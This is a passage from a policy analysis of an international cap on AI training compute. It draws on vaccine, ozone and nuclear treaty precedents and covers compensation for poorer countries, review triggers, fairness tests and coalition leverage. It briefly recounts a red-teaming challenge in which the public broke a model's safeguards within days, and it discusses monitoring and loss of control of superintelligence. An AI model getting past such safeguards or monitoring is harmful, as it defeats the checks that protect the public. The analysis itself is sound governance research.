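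Governments took account of malaria when they negotiated the Stockholm Convention of 2001, a global treaty on long-lasting pollutants. The treaty ends the use of DDT in farming, but lets countries produce and use it against disease-carrying insects if they follow WHO guidance and have no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. Countries that use this exemption must register and report how much DDT they use. A government in a malarial country could therefore weigh the risk of DDT against that of malaria, while a government in northern Europe could ban it outright.

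### How one country's caution spreads

The CDC's committee did the job the American government had given it, protecting Americans. Its decision did not prevent India or Ghana from choosing differently. Yet Schwartz (2008), in *Eliminating risk*, takes RotaShield as a clear example of American health policy's immense influence on other countries, even when their circumstances call for a different response.

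This was partly because health ministers who wanted RotaShield had no one to order it from after Wyeth stopped making it. A compute cap could cut off supply in the same way, even to countries that never signed the treaty.

Donors can also extend one country's decision to the countries they fund. GAVI, an international fund that helps poor countries buy vaccines, buys them through UNICEF, which can purchase only vaccines the WHO has approved. MIT Technology Review describes how GlaxoSmithKline had to satisfy each of these bodies before most poor countries could get its vaccine Rotarix. These checks protect children from bad products, but they also prevent a government without its own money from acting on its own judgement of the risk.

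Companies usually test products where they expect to sell them at high prices, so evidence from rich countries spreads more easily than evidence suited to poor ones. After RotaShield, the WHO asked GlaxoSmithKline to develop its vaccine for rich and poor countries at the same time, and the company chose to sell it in Latin America first. Ministers there could judge the vaccine by results from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela.

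Doctors could work out what the world lost without RotaShield because the vaccine existed and researchers had counted the children who were dying. Under a strict cap, no one would train the forbidden models, so a poorer country would have no trial results to support its case for an exception.

These cases are also one-sided, because people cite them as examples of too much caution. In 1960 and 1961 an American regulator repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Those children would have been better off if their countries had also refused it.

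### When one country's risk is everyone's

The bowel obstruction linked to RotaShield harms only the vaccinated child, so India could have used the vaccine without endangering anyone in the United States. The best outcome was for the two countries to make different choices. The same is largely true of Golden Rice, although seeds and pollen can cross a border. Letting each country choose doesn't work for a dangerous AI model, because a model trained in one country could cause a catastrophe in all of them.

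Suppose there are 100 countries, and a new technology is worth 5 units to the country that adopts it. If the technology carries an expected harm of 1 unit that falls only on that country, the country should adopt it. If every country suffers that expected harm, the total expected harm is 100 units, and the technology is worth having only if its benefits also spread widely. If every country gained 5 units, the total gain would be 500.

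Leaving the choice to each government also makes a mistake more likely. If any of twenty governments could approve a model, the one that most underestimated the danger would probably approve it first, and the other nineteen would share the consequences. By contrast, if India had misjudged RotaShield, only children in India would have suffered.

DDT falls between these cases. It travels through air and water and enters the food chain far from where people use it, which is why governments wanted a treaty. But the harm grows with the amount used, and spraying indoor walls takes much less than spraying fields, so an exemption for malaria control adds little to everyone else's risk. The same reasoning would not apply to a compute cap, because a single exempted training run might cause a catastrophe.

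Some risks from AI stay within one country. If a medical chatbot gives bad advice, the patients who use it suffer, and a country with few doctors could sensibly accept more such errors than a country with many. Governments can set different rules for such risks, as they could have done for RotaShield. But a government that wanted permission to train a model above the cap would have to show that the model was safe for everyone, not only that its own people needed it.

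## What treaty terms could move the cost off poorer countries?

Money and guaranteed access to existing models could offset some of what poorer countries would lose under a strict cap, and a good review clause could shorten the time they bear the loss, but no terms would remove all of it. Letting poorer countries train larger models than everyone else, a concession modeled on environmental treaties, would probably defeat the cap.

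### Later deadlines and lighter duties

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to end the use of gases that destroy the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the gases per person each year could delay every cut by ten years. Rich countries gave up CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Governments also gave developing countries a later deadline for HCFCs, which replaced CFCs but also damage the ozone layer. Switch TV, a Kenyan broadcaster, gives the deadlines as 2020 for developed countries and 2030 for developing ones.

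The arrangement worked. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that the world has almost completely phased out nearly 100 gases. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) found that the 147 developing countries were ahead of their HCFC phase-out schedule. According to Finke, no country has withdrawn from the treaty.

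The extra ten years did little harm because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount of gas released worldwide, and developing countries released only a small part of it. The delay also gave companies in rich countries time to develop replacements that poorer countries could then buy.

The 1992 UN climate convention made the same idea a formal principle, called common but differentiated responsibilities. Every country has a duty to protect the climate, but rich countries should do more because they have caused more of the problem and can afford more. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only industrialised countries accepted binding limits on their emissions. The United States never ratified it, partly because China and India had no limits, and within ten years China was the world's largest emitter. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. Finke notes that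 only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

The Kyoto Protocol shows the risk of exempting countries by income. A compute cap that exempted middle-income countries in 2025 would have left China free to train frontier models.

### Why a higher cap for some countries would fail

Exempting only small or very poor countries would not remove the danger, because a single exempted training run might be enough for a catastrophe. With CFCs, if exempt countries release a tenth of the world's total, the others can still prevent nine-tenths of the damage. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the nuclear treaty has been useful even though a few countries acquired the bomb, but that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

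Suppose each training run above the cap has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and exempt countries carry out twenty such runs. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 per cent. The number of runs might also grow quickly if foreign companies moved their training to exempt countries.

A higher limit for poorer countries is also hard to justify, even if it is safe. If models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP are harmless, the states should raise the cap for everyone, and if they are dangerous, nobody should train them. One possible exception is an allowance that lets latecomers match models the leaders already have. The largest training run described earlier used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have since improved threefold a year for two years, a latecomer could match that model with a ninth of the compute, about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The allowance would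 have to shrink as algorithms improved, and underestimating that improvement could let a latecomer train a model more capable than any before it. Such a run would probably also cost at least tens of millions of dollars, so the allowance would help South Korea more than Ghana.

Treaty duties other than the cap itself can safely differ between countries. Scher and colleagues would give every country 120 days to find its larger clusters of AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. They also describe a staged version that starts with data centres of more than 100,000 chips and works down to smaller ones, which could give a shared university cluster in Cape Town much longer to comply than a company's large data centre in Texas. Their draft already has only members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. These terms would spare poorer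 countries some expense but would not make up for the benefits they lose under the cap.

### The nuclear treaty's bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Under the same article, countries that can help them do this commit to helping, with attention to the needs of developing areas.

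The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been much better at attracting members than at spreading nuclear power. It has 191 parties, and inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends the inspectors, also runs projects that train people in poorer countries to use nuclear technology. But more than half a century after the treaty took effect, Africa has only one working nuclear power station, in South Africa, and the right to buy a reactor does little for a government that cannot afford one.

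Suppliers also became more cautious after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the treaty, but exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment. Many developing countries that had signed complained that these restrictions took back part of what Article IV had promised them.

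India objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is discriminatory. The treaty allows only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep such weapons, and it sets no deadline for their promise to negotiate disarmament. India never signed, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let it buy civilian nuclear fuel and technology. A large country had gained the benefit the treaty offers without accepting its limits on weapons, which made the treaty look like a worse deal to countries that had complied.

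A compute cap that left existing models in service would invite the same objection, but it would have an advantage over the nuclear treaty because countries can share the benefits of AI models in a way they can't share those of nuclear weapons. A Kenyan clinic, for example, can use an American company's model without being able to train one.

### What access would poorer countries get?

Scher and colleagues model their draft's preamble on the nuclear treaty's and, like that treaty, use access as a reason to join. Only parties could own large clusters of AI chips, and chip sales would normally be allowed to parties but refused to non-parties. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, because the Executive Council would have to approve each transfer unanimously. Non-parties could still rent chips over the internet, though the drafters mention banning that too if necessary.

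For a poorer country, this offer is weaker than Article IV. It lets the country buy chips but doesn't help pay for them. It also doesn't oblige any company to keep existing models available or to charge a price that a district hospital could afford. After the interruption to Anthropic's models in June 2026, a cautious government would want that obligation in writing. A treaty could require suppliers to give several years' notice before withdrawing a model, or to leave a copy with a neutral body that could run the model if the supplier withdrew it.

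*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar exchange, in which only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced chips. An international agency would check the rules and have a duty to promote research and share benefits. Belfield points out that withholding chips would be a strong threat, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This leverage helps to enforce a cap, but it would also make it easy for the suppliers to break their side of the bargain.

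Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress draft, contains the most generous offer. A group of rich countries led by the United States would build advanced AI together. Countries that stopped training their own frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also split 10 per cent of the project's shares, half equally and half by population.

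If 180 countries with 7 billion people qualified, a country of 100 million would own about 0.1 per cent of the project. If the project ever paid its owners $1 trillion a year, that country would receive about $1 billion, or $10 a person. But the profits would come from training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. A strict cap would forbid those runs, so these profits would not be available to fund it.

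### How the ozone treaty paid for compliance

The Multilateral Fund, set up in 1991, pays for developing countries to meet their obligations under the Montreal Protocol, for example by converting a refrigerator factory to a different gas. According to the fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. Developing countries had eliminated 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by the harm each gas does to the ozone layer. The fund had therefore paid out roughly $7,600 for each weighted tonne eliminated.

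The Multilateral Fund is still active. Its *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved $111 million at one meeting in July for projects in 93 countries and two wider programmes.

The fund had an advantage that a fund for a compute cap would lack. Its projects could replace what countries gave up, because a refrigerator with a new gas still keeps food cold. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists accessible alternatives, sufficient money and reliable monitoring among the things the treaty still needs. A fund for a compute cap could help a clinic replace a forbidden model with an existing one, but the existing one might not do the same job.

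The Montreal Protocol could also survive some leakage. The Environmental Investigation Agency is concerned that HCFC production has exceeded consumption every year since 2014. The surplus totals 19,976 tonnes, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, which is more than a year and a half of developing countries' current use. That much gas is a setback for the ozone layer, but a comparable surplus of AI chips outside monitored facilities could be enough to train a forbidden model.

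Dividing money by the fund's method would also miss many of the people a cap could hurt. Countries that had used little of the gases received only $350 million, about 8 per cent of the total, because they had few factories to convert. If a fund for a compute cap paid countries for cancelled training runs, India or Brazil might qualify, while Malawi would get almost nothing. Malawi's loss would come from models that others never trained, so its payment would have to depend on population and income.

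### What donors have paid for AI so far

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort benefit-sharing proposals by what a government would share. It could provide the means to develop AI, such as chips, data and training for engineers. It could make finished models cheaper or free. Or it could give recipients part of the money that AI earns, to spend on whatever they needed most.

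Donors have promised small sums, which the table compares with funds for the ozone layer and the climate. The climate figure comes from Devex's *Green Climate Fund hits record $3.26B in project finance for 2025*, the figure for the computing network comes from Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), and the other AI figures come from Dennis and colleagues.

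| Scheme | Amount | What has happened to the money |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund, ozone layer | $5.14 billion since 1991 | $3.90 billion paid out |
| Green Climate Fund | $3.26 billion in 2025 | Approved |
| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Pledged in 2024 |
| AI for development in Africa, from Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others | $100 million | Committed in 2023 |
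| Canadian and British plan for an "equal compute network" | $10 million | Committed by 2025 |
| US Export-Import Bank finance for foreign buyers of American AI | nearly $8 million | Authorised, 2020 to 2023 |

These figures are pledges and don't show how much money has reached a school or laboratory. The Multilateral Fund has paid out only about three-quarters of what donors pledged. A UN advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, but in July 2026 the Group of 77 was still asking for voluntary funding to build AI skills and institutions, which suggests that little had arrived.

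Fabro Steibel, who runs a Brazilian research institute, has proposed a "GAVI for AI", modelled on the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries. Countries would buy computing power together, with one group managing the money, another deciding what to buy and a third sharing it out. In a discussion that Digital Watch recorded, Steibel said that Brazil had 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power. An OpenAI representative replied that the problem was wider than unequal access, because everyone needed more computing power.

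A strict cap could ease that shortage, because companies would need fewer chips for training and could use the rest to run existing models. It could also make sharing chips safer. Dennis and colleagues worry that wider access to chips would help people build dangerous systems, but Scher and colleagues explain that with today's methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. A donor could therefore give an African university a cluster with slow connections, which would run models well but be nearly useless for training large ones.

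Free software is not enough by itself, because people may lack the data, computers and expertise to use an openly licensed model (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*). As of that report, no AI system had qualified under the main international standard for digital public goods, which are open tools that serve development.

Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which plans around promised benefits can end up worse off if the donor withdraws them, and that powerful states could use the threat of withdrawal to dictate policy. A treaty could reduce these risks by requiring donors to pay several years of contributions into a fund before the cap took effect. Patent terms can also make transferred technology hard to adapt, as happened with some of what rich countries provided under the Kyoto Protocol.

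### When should the cap rise?

A review clause can limit the damage from an overly strict cap only if it specifies what evidence would lead states to raise the cap. Finke imagines gradual increases and rates possible triggers for them on several criteria. The most important is accuracy, or whether the trigger reflects an actual fall in risk. The second is sovereignty, because governments want to keep some freedom to change course. The third is how easily everyone can verify that the condition has been met. The table gives some of the ratings.

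| Trigger for raising the cap | Accuracy | Respect for sovereignty | Ease of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High |
| A joint international AI project | Medium | Low | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

Incidents are easy to count, and one database lists 370 for 2025, but a period without incidents involving today's models is weak evidence about larger models. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. A joint project would let governments decide together when to slow down, though it would still need rules for when to proceed.

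Progress in safety is the best guide to the risk but the hardest to define. One possible test is to pay people to break a model's safeguards and raise the cap if they fail. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get forbidden answers to ten questions, and none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a later version of the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Raising a cap after the first result would have been too early.

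Nobody can yet write a reliable test, so the new organisation Finke recommends would have five years to propose one. If the parties could not agree on its proposal by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This follows the ozone treaties, in which governments first agreed to study the problem and settled the binding limits two years later. The AI agreement would instead set the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

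Countries that are losing from the cap have a great deal at stake in what happens when governments disagree. Finke's plan lets the cap eventually lapse unless the parties renew it, while the draft by Scher and colleagues keeps it in place until the Executive Council agrees to change it. Under that draft, all parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. The head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The draft therefore has a fast way to tighten the cap but no equally fast way to loosen it.

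None of the triggers in the table measures what people lose while they wait. A treaty could require the technical body to publish every application it refuses for a run above the cap, along with the run's expected benefit. A health ministry could then cite a rejected tuberculosis project instead of arguing about models nobody had described.

States could also test whether the cap is too strict by training one model slightly above it at a supervised site. If the model passed its safety tests, they would raise the limit for everyone and repeat the process. If the limit started at 10^24 FLOP and tripled every year, it would pass 10^26 in the fifth year. Each step would carry some risk, and a model that passed its tests could still turn out to be dangerous.

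### Compensation from outside AI

If only a forbidden model could have found a cure for drug-resistant malaria, donated chips and free access to every existing model would not produce it. Even a quick review of the cap would come too late for people who had already died. When a benefit needs a larger training run than the cap allows, governments can only compensate for its loss with something else, such as mosquito nets, clinics or ordinary medical research.

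Compensation would have to be far larger than any amount in the table of AI schemes. In the earlier illustration, a strict cap cost 5.4 billion people in poorer countries 1 per cent of their income, or $227 billion a year. The Green Climate Fund's record year would cover about 1.4 per cent of that. Full compensation would take about 0.3 per cent of the rich group's income each year, which rich countries could afford but have not offered for AI. The money would have to come from ordinary taxes, because a strict cap would shrink the AI profits that benefit-sharing schemes are meant to divide.

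Nobody could calculate the right payment for each country, since nobody would know what the forbidden models might have done. A fixed sum per person, larger in poorer countries, would avoid that problem. It could save many lives if governments spent it well, though mostly not those of the people the forbidden models would have helped.

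## When is a cap level fair, and who has the power to change it?

Under each of five common tests of fairness, a strict cap is fairer if rich countries compensate poorer ones for what it costs them. Whether a strict cap is fairer than a looser one depends on the test. In practice, the countries that control AI chips would probably decide both how strict the cap is and whether to pay compensation, and they would have little need to pay countries that cannot train large models anyway.

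This section compares a strict cap of 10^24 FLOP, the same cap with yearly payments that cover poorer countries' lost income, and a looser cap of, say, 10^26 FLOP. Suppose the strict cap lasts ten years and costs the rich group 2 per cent of income a year and the poorer group 1 per cent, as in the earlier illustration. Suppose also that the looser cap avoids these losses but adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. Nobody knows the true figures, but using the same ones for every test shows where the tests differ.

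### Total welfare and extra weight for the worse off

The simplest test of whether a cap is fair is to add up everyone's expected gains and losses. By Jones's method, with utility equal to the logarithm of income, a year of life is worth about 6.4 years of consumption to someone with an income of $60,000 and 3.75 to someone with an income of $4,200. If both have 40 years left to live, extinction would mean losing the equivalent of 256 and 150 years of consumption respectively, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 under the strict cap. Across both groups, the strict cap does less expected harm if the looser one adds more than about 0.07 percentage points of extinction risk, so the strict cap is better if the added risk is 0.1 points. If the strict cap reduced income by ten times as much, the threshold would be about 0.75 points, and the looser cap would be better at that same added risk.

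Small probabilities matter this much because the loss is so large. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But he is wary of settling the matter by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge loss, which decision theorists still dispute.

Compensation raises total welfare whichever cap is better, because a dollar does far more good in the poorer group than in the rich one.

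A prioritarian would also give extra weight to the poorer group's gains and losses. This strengthens the case for compensation but barely affects the choice of cap, because the extra weight applies to the poorer group's lives as well as its income. The threshold falls from 0.070 to no lower than 0.067, however large the weight. The weight would matter more if poorer people had more to gain from AI. If the strict cap cost them 3 per cent of income a year, their own threshold would be 0.2, and a large enough weight would favour the looser cap.

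### The strongest individual complaint

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up losses across people. In one of his examples, an engineer is trapped in the equipment broadcasting the World Cup final, and rescuing her would interrupt the match for a billion viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue her, however many viewers there are, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. His theory, contractualism, asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

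The strongest complaint against either a strict cap or a looser one is about a death. Under the strict cap, a patient might die of drug-resistant tuberculosis that a forbidden model could have helped to cure, while under the looser cap, a permitted model might kill everyone. Contractualists disagree about how to compare such complaints when the outcome is uncertain.

On the ex ante view, each person's complaint depends on the risk they face beforehand. Suppose the drug would raise the patient's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, and the forbidden models would have a 10 per cent chance of producing it in time. The strict cap then lowers the patient's chance of survival by 2 percentage points, twenty times the risk the looser cap imposes on anyone. This view therefore favours the looser cap, even though it endangers eight billion people. If the chance of getting the drug were below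 0.5 per cent, the patient's complaint would be weaker than everyone else's. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism then AMF* applies similar reasoning to charity, where contractualism may favour helping poor individuals now over reducing the risk of extinction.

The ex post view is based on how people would fare once the results were known. Steuwer (2021) rejects this view in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, but thinks its supporters should discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed. With the same numbers, the looser cap does even better, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the drug would have saved somebody and only a 0.1 per cent chance that the looser cap kills anybody.

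A patient may have a serious complaint against the cap even if nobody can name them. Steuwer imagines a dust cloud over California that will kill one person out of forty million, someone with a rare genetic condition. Nobody knows who it is, but that person's fate is already fixed, so Steuwer gives their complaint the full weight of a complaint against certain death, not the tiny weight of one against a small risk. People who already have drug-resistant tuberculosis are in a similar position, except that nobody knows whether the models forbidden by the cap would produce a cure.

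Endörfer focuses more on what we owe the person who is actually harmed. In one example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to aeroplane debris. His risk was only one in a million, but ten million people lived under flight paths, so somebody was likely to be hit. Endörfer objects that the ex ante view can justify compensating Jeb only for that tiny risk, and argues that he is owed compensation for the harm itself. Under a looser cap, governments could compensate the victims of a cyberattack for their harm, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive the money. Under a strict cap, governments could make up for lost income but not for a death.

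### Consent

Häggström compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first. Giving every person on Earth a veto would block almost any large project, so Häggström calls for democratic consent from a well-informed population instead.

By this test, the looser cap is unfair until people have agreed to its risk. Agreeing once would not be enough, because each new model adds to the danger. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If every new model carried a 2 per cent risk, the total chance of extinction would pass 50 per cent after 35 models.

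A strict cap can also affect people who never agreed to it, such as the tuberculosis patient. Most people think imposing a danger on someone requires more consent than withholding a benefit they never had. This favours a strict cap, though people could vote for a looser one. Payments might persuade poorer governments to accept a strict cap, but their citizens may not agree to it.

### Responsibility and ability to pay

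During the COVID-19 pandemic, Manchester Metropolitan University confined students who were at little risk to protect other people. *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (John and Curran, 2021) argues that this was easier to justify than forcing women to attend breast-cancer screening, because people who skip screening endanger nobody else. For John and Curran, it matters who imposes a risk on whom, and a calculation of total costs and benefits leaves this out even if it gives extra weight to the disadvantaged.

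By this reasoning, governments may stop companies from training dangerous models even if the companies suffer heavy losses. But a farmer in Malawi who loses a better crop adviser hasn't put anyone in danger. The countries whose companies created the danger have the strongest duty to make up the farmer's loss, and they are also the ones that can afford to.

Rich countries could reply that the cap also protects a farmer in a poor country, and that this benefit may outweigh the farmer's losses. That may be true, but a country that creates a risk cannot charge the people it endangers for holding back. The reply is stronger from a rich country that trains no frontier models, because it has no special responsibility for the risk and its wealth is the only reason it should pay.

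The table gives each test's verdict with the assumed figures.

| Test | Fairer cap | Does compensation help? | What could reverse the choice of cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected welfare | Strict | Yes | Less than 0.07 points of added extinction risk, or much larger benefits |
| Extra weight for the worse off | Strict | Yes, even more | Poorer people losing more than about 1.5 per cent of income a year |
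| Strongest individual complaint | Looser | Yes, except for those who die | Less than a 0.5 per cent chance of the drug (ex ante view) |
| Consent of those exposed | Strict | Yes, if it wins agreement freely | Informed majority support for the looser cap |
| Responsibility and ability to pay | Strict | Yes, it is a duty | Evidence that the models endanger only their users |

The agreement on compensation rests partly on a general argument for helping poor people, since rich countries could make the same payments under a looser cap. But a strict cap gives rich countries a specific reason to pay.

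### Why compensation follows leverage

Suppose a strict cap is worth +10 to country A, which fears a catastrophe, and −3 to country B, which wants to train large models. If A pays B between 3 and 10, both are better off with the cap than without it. A payment of 6.5 would leave each with a gain of 3.5.

But B can ask for this only if it could train the models without A's help. If B needs imported chips and A controls the supply, A can refuse to sell them and get the cap without compensating B. A then gains 10 and B loses 3. If B could smuggle the chips at a cost of 2, defying the cap would be worth only 1 to B, and A could secure its cooperation by paying slightly more than 1.

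A third country, C, is poorer than B and would lose 5 because it relies on models trained elsewhere. It has nothing to withhold, so it gets no payment. Country D would lose only 1, but it makes a part A needs to enforce the cap, so it could demand almost 10. Payments depend on how much a country could obstruct the cap, so the people who lose the most may receive the least.

### Who could change the level

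Scher and colleagues write that power over their proposed agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". The United States and China, the only initial members of its Executive Council, would have to agree on every new policy, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could invite other governments to its debates and admit new members, which Scher and colleagues expect to include states with "specific leverage over AI development". They want to keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

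A poorer country that thought the cap was too strict would therefore have to persuade both Washington and Beijing to loosen it, while one that feared a looser cap would need only one of them to block the change. The two governments would also have power over some projects below the cap. Smaller training runs that require prior approval, including any in Brazil or Kenya, would need written consent from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either inspector could refuse.

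MIRI argues in a separate essay that such a coalition could work without including every country. Few companies can produce advanced AI chips, and the memory these chips need comes mainly from two South Korean firms and one American one. If the coalition included China, the United States and their close allies, outsiders could hardly make modern AI chips, and the ones they already had would wear out. Members would also ban imports of AI services from outside the coalition and could impose sanctions. In extreme cases, they could sabotage or seize equipment.

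The places with the most leverage after the United States and China are Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, all of them rich. If the council adds members according to their leverage, poorer countries may still have no seat.

### Reasons to seek wider consent

MIRI's essay also says countries outside the coalition would still matter, because the coalition would have to monitor them, companies could move forbidden research there, and a few skilled researchers who emigrated could greatly help a rival programme. Research on algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips. MIRI therefore wants members to have access to the coalition's computers, and poorer members to get technical help and have part of their costs covered. It expects small countries to hesitate most, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. These benefits would make it easier to join, but would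 not necessarily make up for what a country lost from the cap.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries and suggests that monitoring costs could also decide how long an agreement lasts. It assumes that both countries pause but keep adding computing power, so a country that secretly restarted could catch up with the leader faster, leaving less time to respond. Cooperation remains worthwhile only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. The numbers are illustrative and the model leaves out third countries, but it suggests why paying such countries to host inspectors or report suspicious shipments could be worthwhile even for a coalition with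 no interest in fairness.

Some poorer countries have resources to bargain with. MIRI proposes restricting the raw materials that outsiders can buy for AI hardware, which would need the help of countries that mine them. Countries with cheap electricity could offer sites for data centres to the coalition or to its rivals. Poor countries without useful minerals or spare electricity have little to bargain with beyond their votes in the UN General Assembly, where the Group of 77 is large enough to pass most resolutions. These resolutions can't force the United States or China to do anything, but they could make a cap look illegitimate and give governments a reason to ignore it.

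### Leaders, followers and the timing of a deal

Two rival powers may not want a moratorium at the same time. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be before each power preferred to pause. If the leader pauses, the follower should pause too when

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

C is the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and P is the leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The chance that racing is safe, s, is set at 0.85. B is the extra speed from racing, which is 1.5 in the example with little uncertainty about who would win. The formula for the leader is the same, with 1 − P in place of P.

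Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning. If the follower pauses, the leader should pause too, however much or little harm losing control would do. If the follower races, the leader should still pause once losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good. The follower should keep racing until losing control would be about 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. A leader can therefore sincerely fear a catastrophe and also benefit from a pause that protects its lead, which makes its motives hard for others to judge.

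Sharing the gains would bring the two closer together. If the loser received 30 per cent of the value of winning, the follower's threshold would fall from 3.7 to about 2.3. The follower is a rival with some chance of winning, such as China, rather than a poor country with none. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

A promise to share is also easier to get before any country has a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything. Once either country had superintelligence, it would no longer have a reason to share. Poorer countries have the same reason to seek binding commitments early, though they have less to offer in return.

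### What environmental agreements suggest

Economists have studied a similar problem in pollution treaties, where each country would rather let the others pay for a cleaner environment. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In the early models, which assume that all countries are alike and get no separate reward for joining, typically only two or three join the treaty.

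Studies disagree about whether large coalitions can form among unequal countries. In the model in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), no more than two countries of different sizes stay in a coalition, and the smaller ones leave first. But *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, cites work in which differences in costs and benefits make larger coalitions possible. Grabisch and colleagues report that large coalitions can form when they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little, so total emissions hardly fall, which may explain why a coalition's size can be a misleading measure of what it achieves.

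A compute cap could also attract many members without becoming much more effective. If forty countries with no large clusters of AI chips joined, the treaty would look more legitimate but would stop few training runs. A coalition that cared only about results would spend its money on the few countries that could otherwise train dangerous models. The comparison with climate has limits, because a country can pollute without anyone's help but can't train a large model without chips. This makes it easier to exclude free-riders from AI than from a cleaner climate.

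Grabisch and colleagues also find that charging countries to leave can make a larger coalition stable. MIRI's agreement includes something similar, requiring a departing country to help neutralise its large clusters within twelve months. South Korea would lose a lot under this rule, but a country without clusters would lose almost nothing. The benefits of membership would be the main thing keeping a poor country in, so the coalition has a practical reason to make them generous.

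### Who speaks for the poor?

People who argue for a higher cap on behalf of the world's poor may be right that a strict cap does harm, but some of them would also gain from a higher one. MIRI points out that AI companies outside the coalition could earn huge profits from more powerful models without being liable for a catastrophe, and would therefore lobby their governments against joining. Their lobbyists could make a more appealing case by talking about helping poor patients than about protecting profits.

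John and Curran describe an imaginary lobbyist from Costa Coffee who interrupts a government meeting about a lockdown. She has good survey evidence that many people miss their daily coffee, and she wants officials to weigh their combined irritation against the lives a lockdown would save. John and Curran consider such small annoyances irrelevant when lives are at stake. An AI company makes a similar argument if it objects to a cap because millions of office workers would be slightly slower. If it instead cites a plausible malaria treatment that needs a model above the cap, officials should still consider the patients, even though the company has a commercial motive.

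When someone argues that a strict cap would hurt poorer countries, one way to judge their sincerity is to ask whether they also support giving those countries access to existing models and money to use them. Someone who worries about a clinic in rural Nigeria should want it to have electricity and today's medical software, whatever happens to the cap. A company that mentions the clinic only when someone proposes a limit on training is probably worried about the limit. If the company would be paid to provide access, its willingness to bear some of the cost is stronger evidence of sincerity than its support for access.

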